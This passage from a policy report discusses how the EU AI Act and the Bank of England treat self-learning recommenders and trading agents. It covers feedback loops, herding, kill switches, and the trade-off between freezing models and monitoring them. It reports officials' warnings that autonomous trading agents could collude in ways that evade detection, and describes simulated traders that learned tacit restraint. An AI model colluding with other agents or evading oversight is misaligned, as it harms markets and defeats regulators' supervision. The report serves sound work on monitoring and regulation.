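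The AI Act is the only one of the three laws to deal with feedback loops by name. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Under Article 43, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification. A provider can therefore get approval for a range of learned changes rather than for a single fixed model.

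Most recommenders and trading systems fall outside these clauses because they are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of very large social networks, but the final law left them out. The list does include systems that target job advertisements and systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the clauses would cover a bank that keeps retraining its credit-scoring model on applicants who adapt to it. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

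### The Bank of England in 2026

British authorities have mostly relied on existing rules while they study the problem. In 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude in ways that evade detection, and said that heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. But *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, from Commons, reports that he told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. If the Bank found a problem, it would tend to approach the firms first and then regulators.

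Parliament's Treasury Committee called this kind of approach "wait-and-see". The Bank of England rejected that description in April 2026, citing its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The tests were to focus on herding, in which many traders buy or sell the same assets at once.

In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify price swings in a crisis. The Bank was working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. As part of this work, Project Logos observes agents built on language models in a simulated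 market. Such agents may herd because they share the same training, so the results may not apply to programs that learn from their own trades.

Breeden also raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. There is a precedent from the flash crash of 2010, when the exchange where the fall began paused trading in its main stock-index future for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to recover soon afterwards, even though the large selling program kept selling.

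A market-wide halt is suited to harms that appear as sudden price moves. It would not address the restraint that Dou and colleagues' simulated traders learned, because that restraint made prices respond less to news and so would never trigger a halt.

Breeden doubted that firms could realistically keep a human in the loop for every action an agent takes, and said that more sophisticated governance might be necessary. One option is for people to approve a policy and its limits instead of each action. Comparing versions properly then matters more, because a policy that learns will keep changing after people approve it.

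In a November speech, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the willingness of traders to buy and sell at stable prices (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the committee noted in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and the interactions between them.

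The committee judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wanted safeguards to grow as the agents' authority grew, and recognised that harm could occur even if each agent worked as intended. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in October. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures do not show how many of the agents learn from their own results.

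### The case against new rules

Freezing a system that needs to adapt makes it perform worse. In the example where a television series changed tastes, a feed that kept its launch model would get 12.9 clicks per 100 showings instead of 14.4.

A frozen trading program can be dangerous as well as unprofitable. The market maker in the earlier example earns one cent on an ordinary trade and loses four cents on a trade with a better-informed customer. If one customer in ten is informed, it makes an average of half a cent per trade. If a crisis raises that share to three in ten, it loses an average of half a cent. A program that refits its forecasts can widen its quotes and stay in the market, but a frozen one keeps losing money until somebody switches it off, which removes a trading partner when other traders most need one.

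This is a strong argument against banning or severely delaying updates, but a weak one against monitoring. A reference copy runs in the background and uses only computing power. Keeping 1% of users on the launch model would reduce clicks by about 0.1% in the television example, and a company could make that loss smaller by using a smaller group or replacing the old model more often.

Opponents can also say that the present rules are enough. A firm is responsible for manipulating a market whether its program learned to do so or an employee wrote the instructions. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reviewed the algorithmic trading rules in 2021 and found no fundamental problems with them. For banks and insurers, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* points to each firm's own risk management and the supervision of individual firms as ways to reduce the risks.

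Supervising firms one at a time can miss a problem that arises only when they interact. Suppose two firms each run the toy trading program with half of the larger sum. Each program would be stable alone and could pass its yearly validation. But if both trade the same share and learn from the same returns, together they have the full sum, and the swings grow. Competition law has a similar gap where it requires proof that rivals communicated, because the simulated traders never communicated.

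Uniform rules could make herding worse. If every firm had to stop trading after the same loss, many would leave the market at the same time. The EU's trading rules partly avoid this by requiring limits but letting each firm set most of the values. A market-wide halt at least applies equally to buyers and sellers.

Evidence that learning algorithms harm real markets is thin, partly because outsiders cannot find out which firms use which algorithms. The most serious objection is that, without such evidence, rules based on simulations may target the wrong thing. Requiring firms to keep every deployed version, as Nasdaq does for its order type, along with the data needed to rerun it, would help fill that gap without restricting what any program may learn. To find a problem like the one with the two firms, though, a regulator would have to run both firms' programs together in a simulated market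 where prices respond to their orders.
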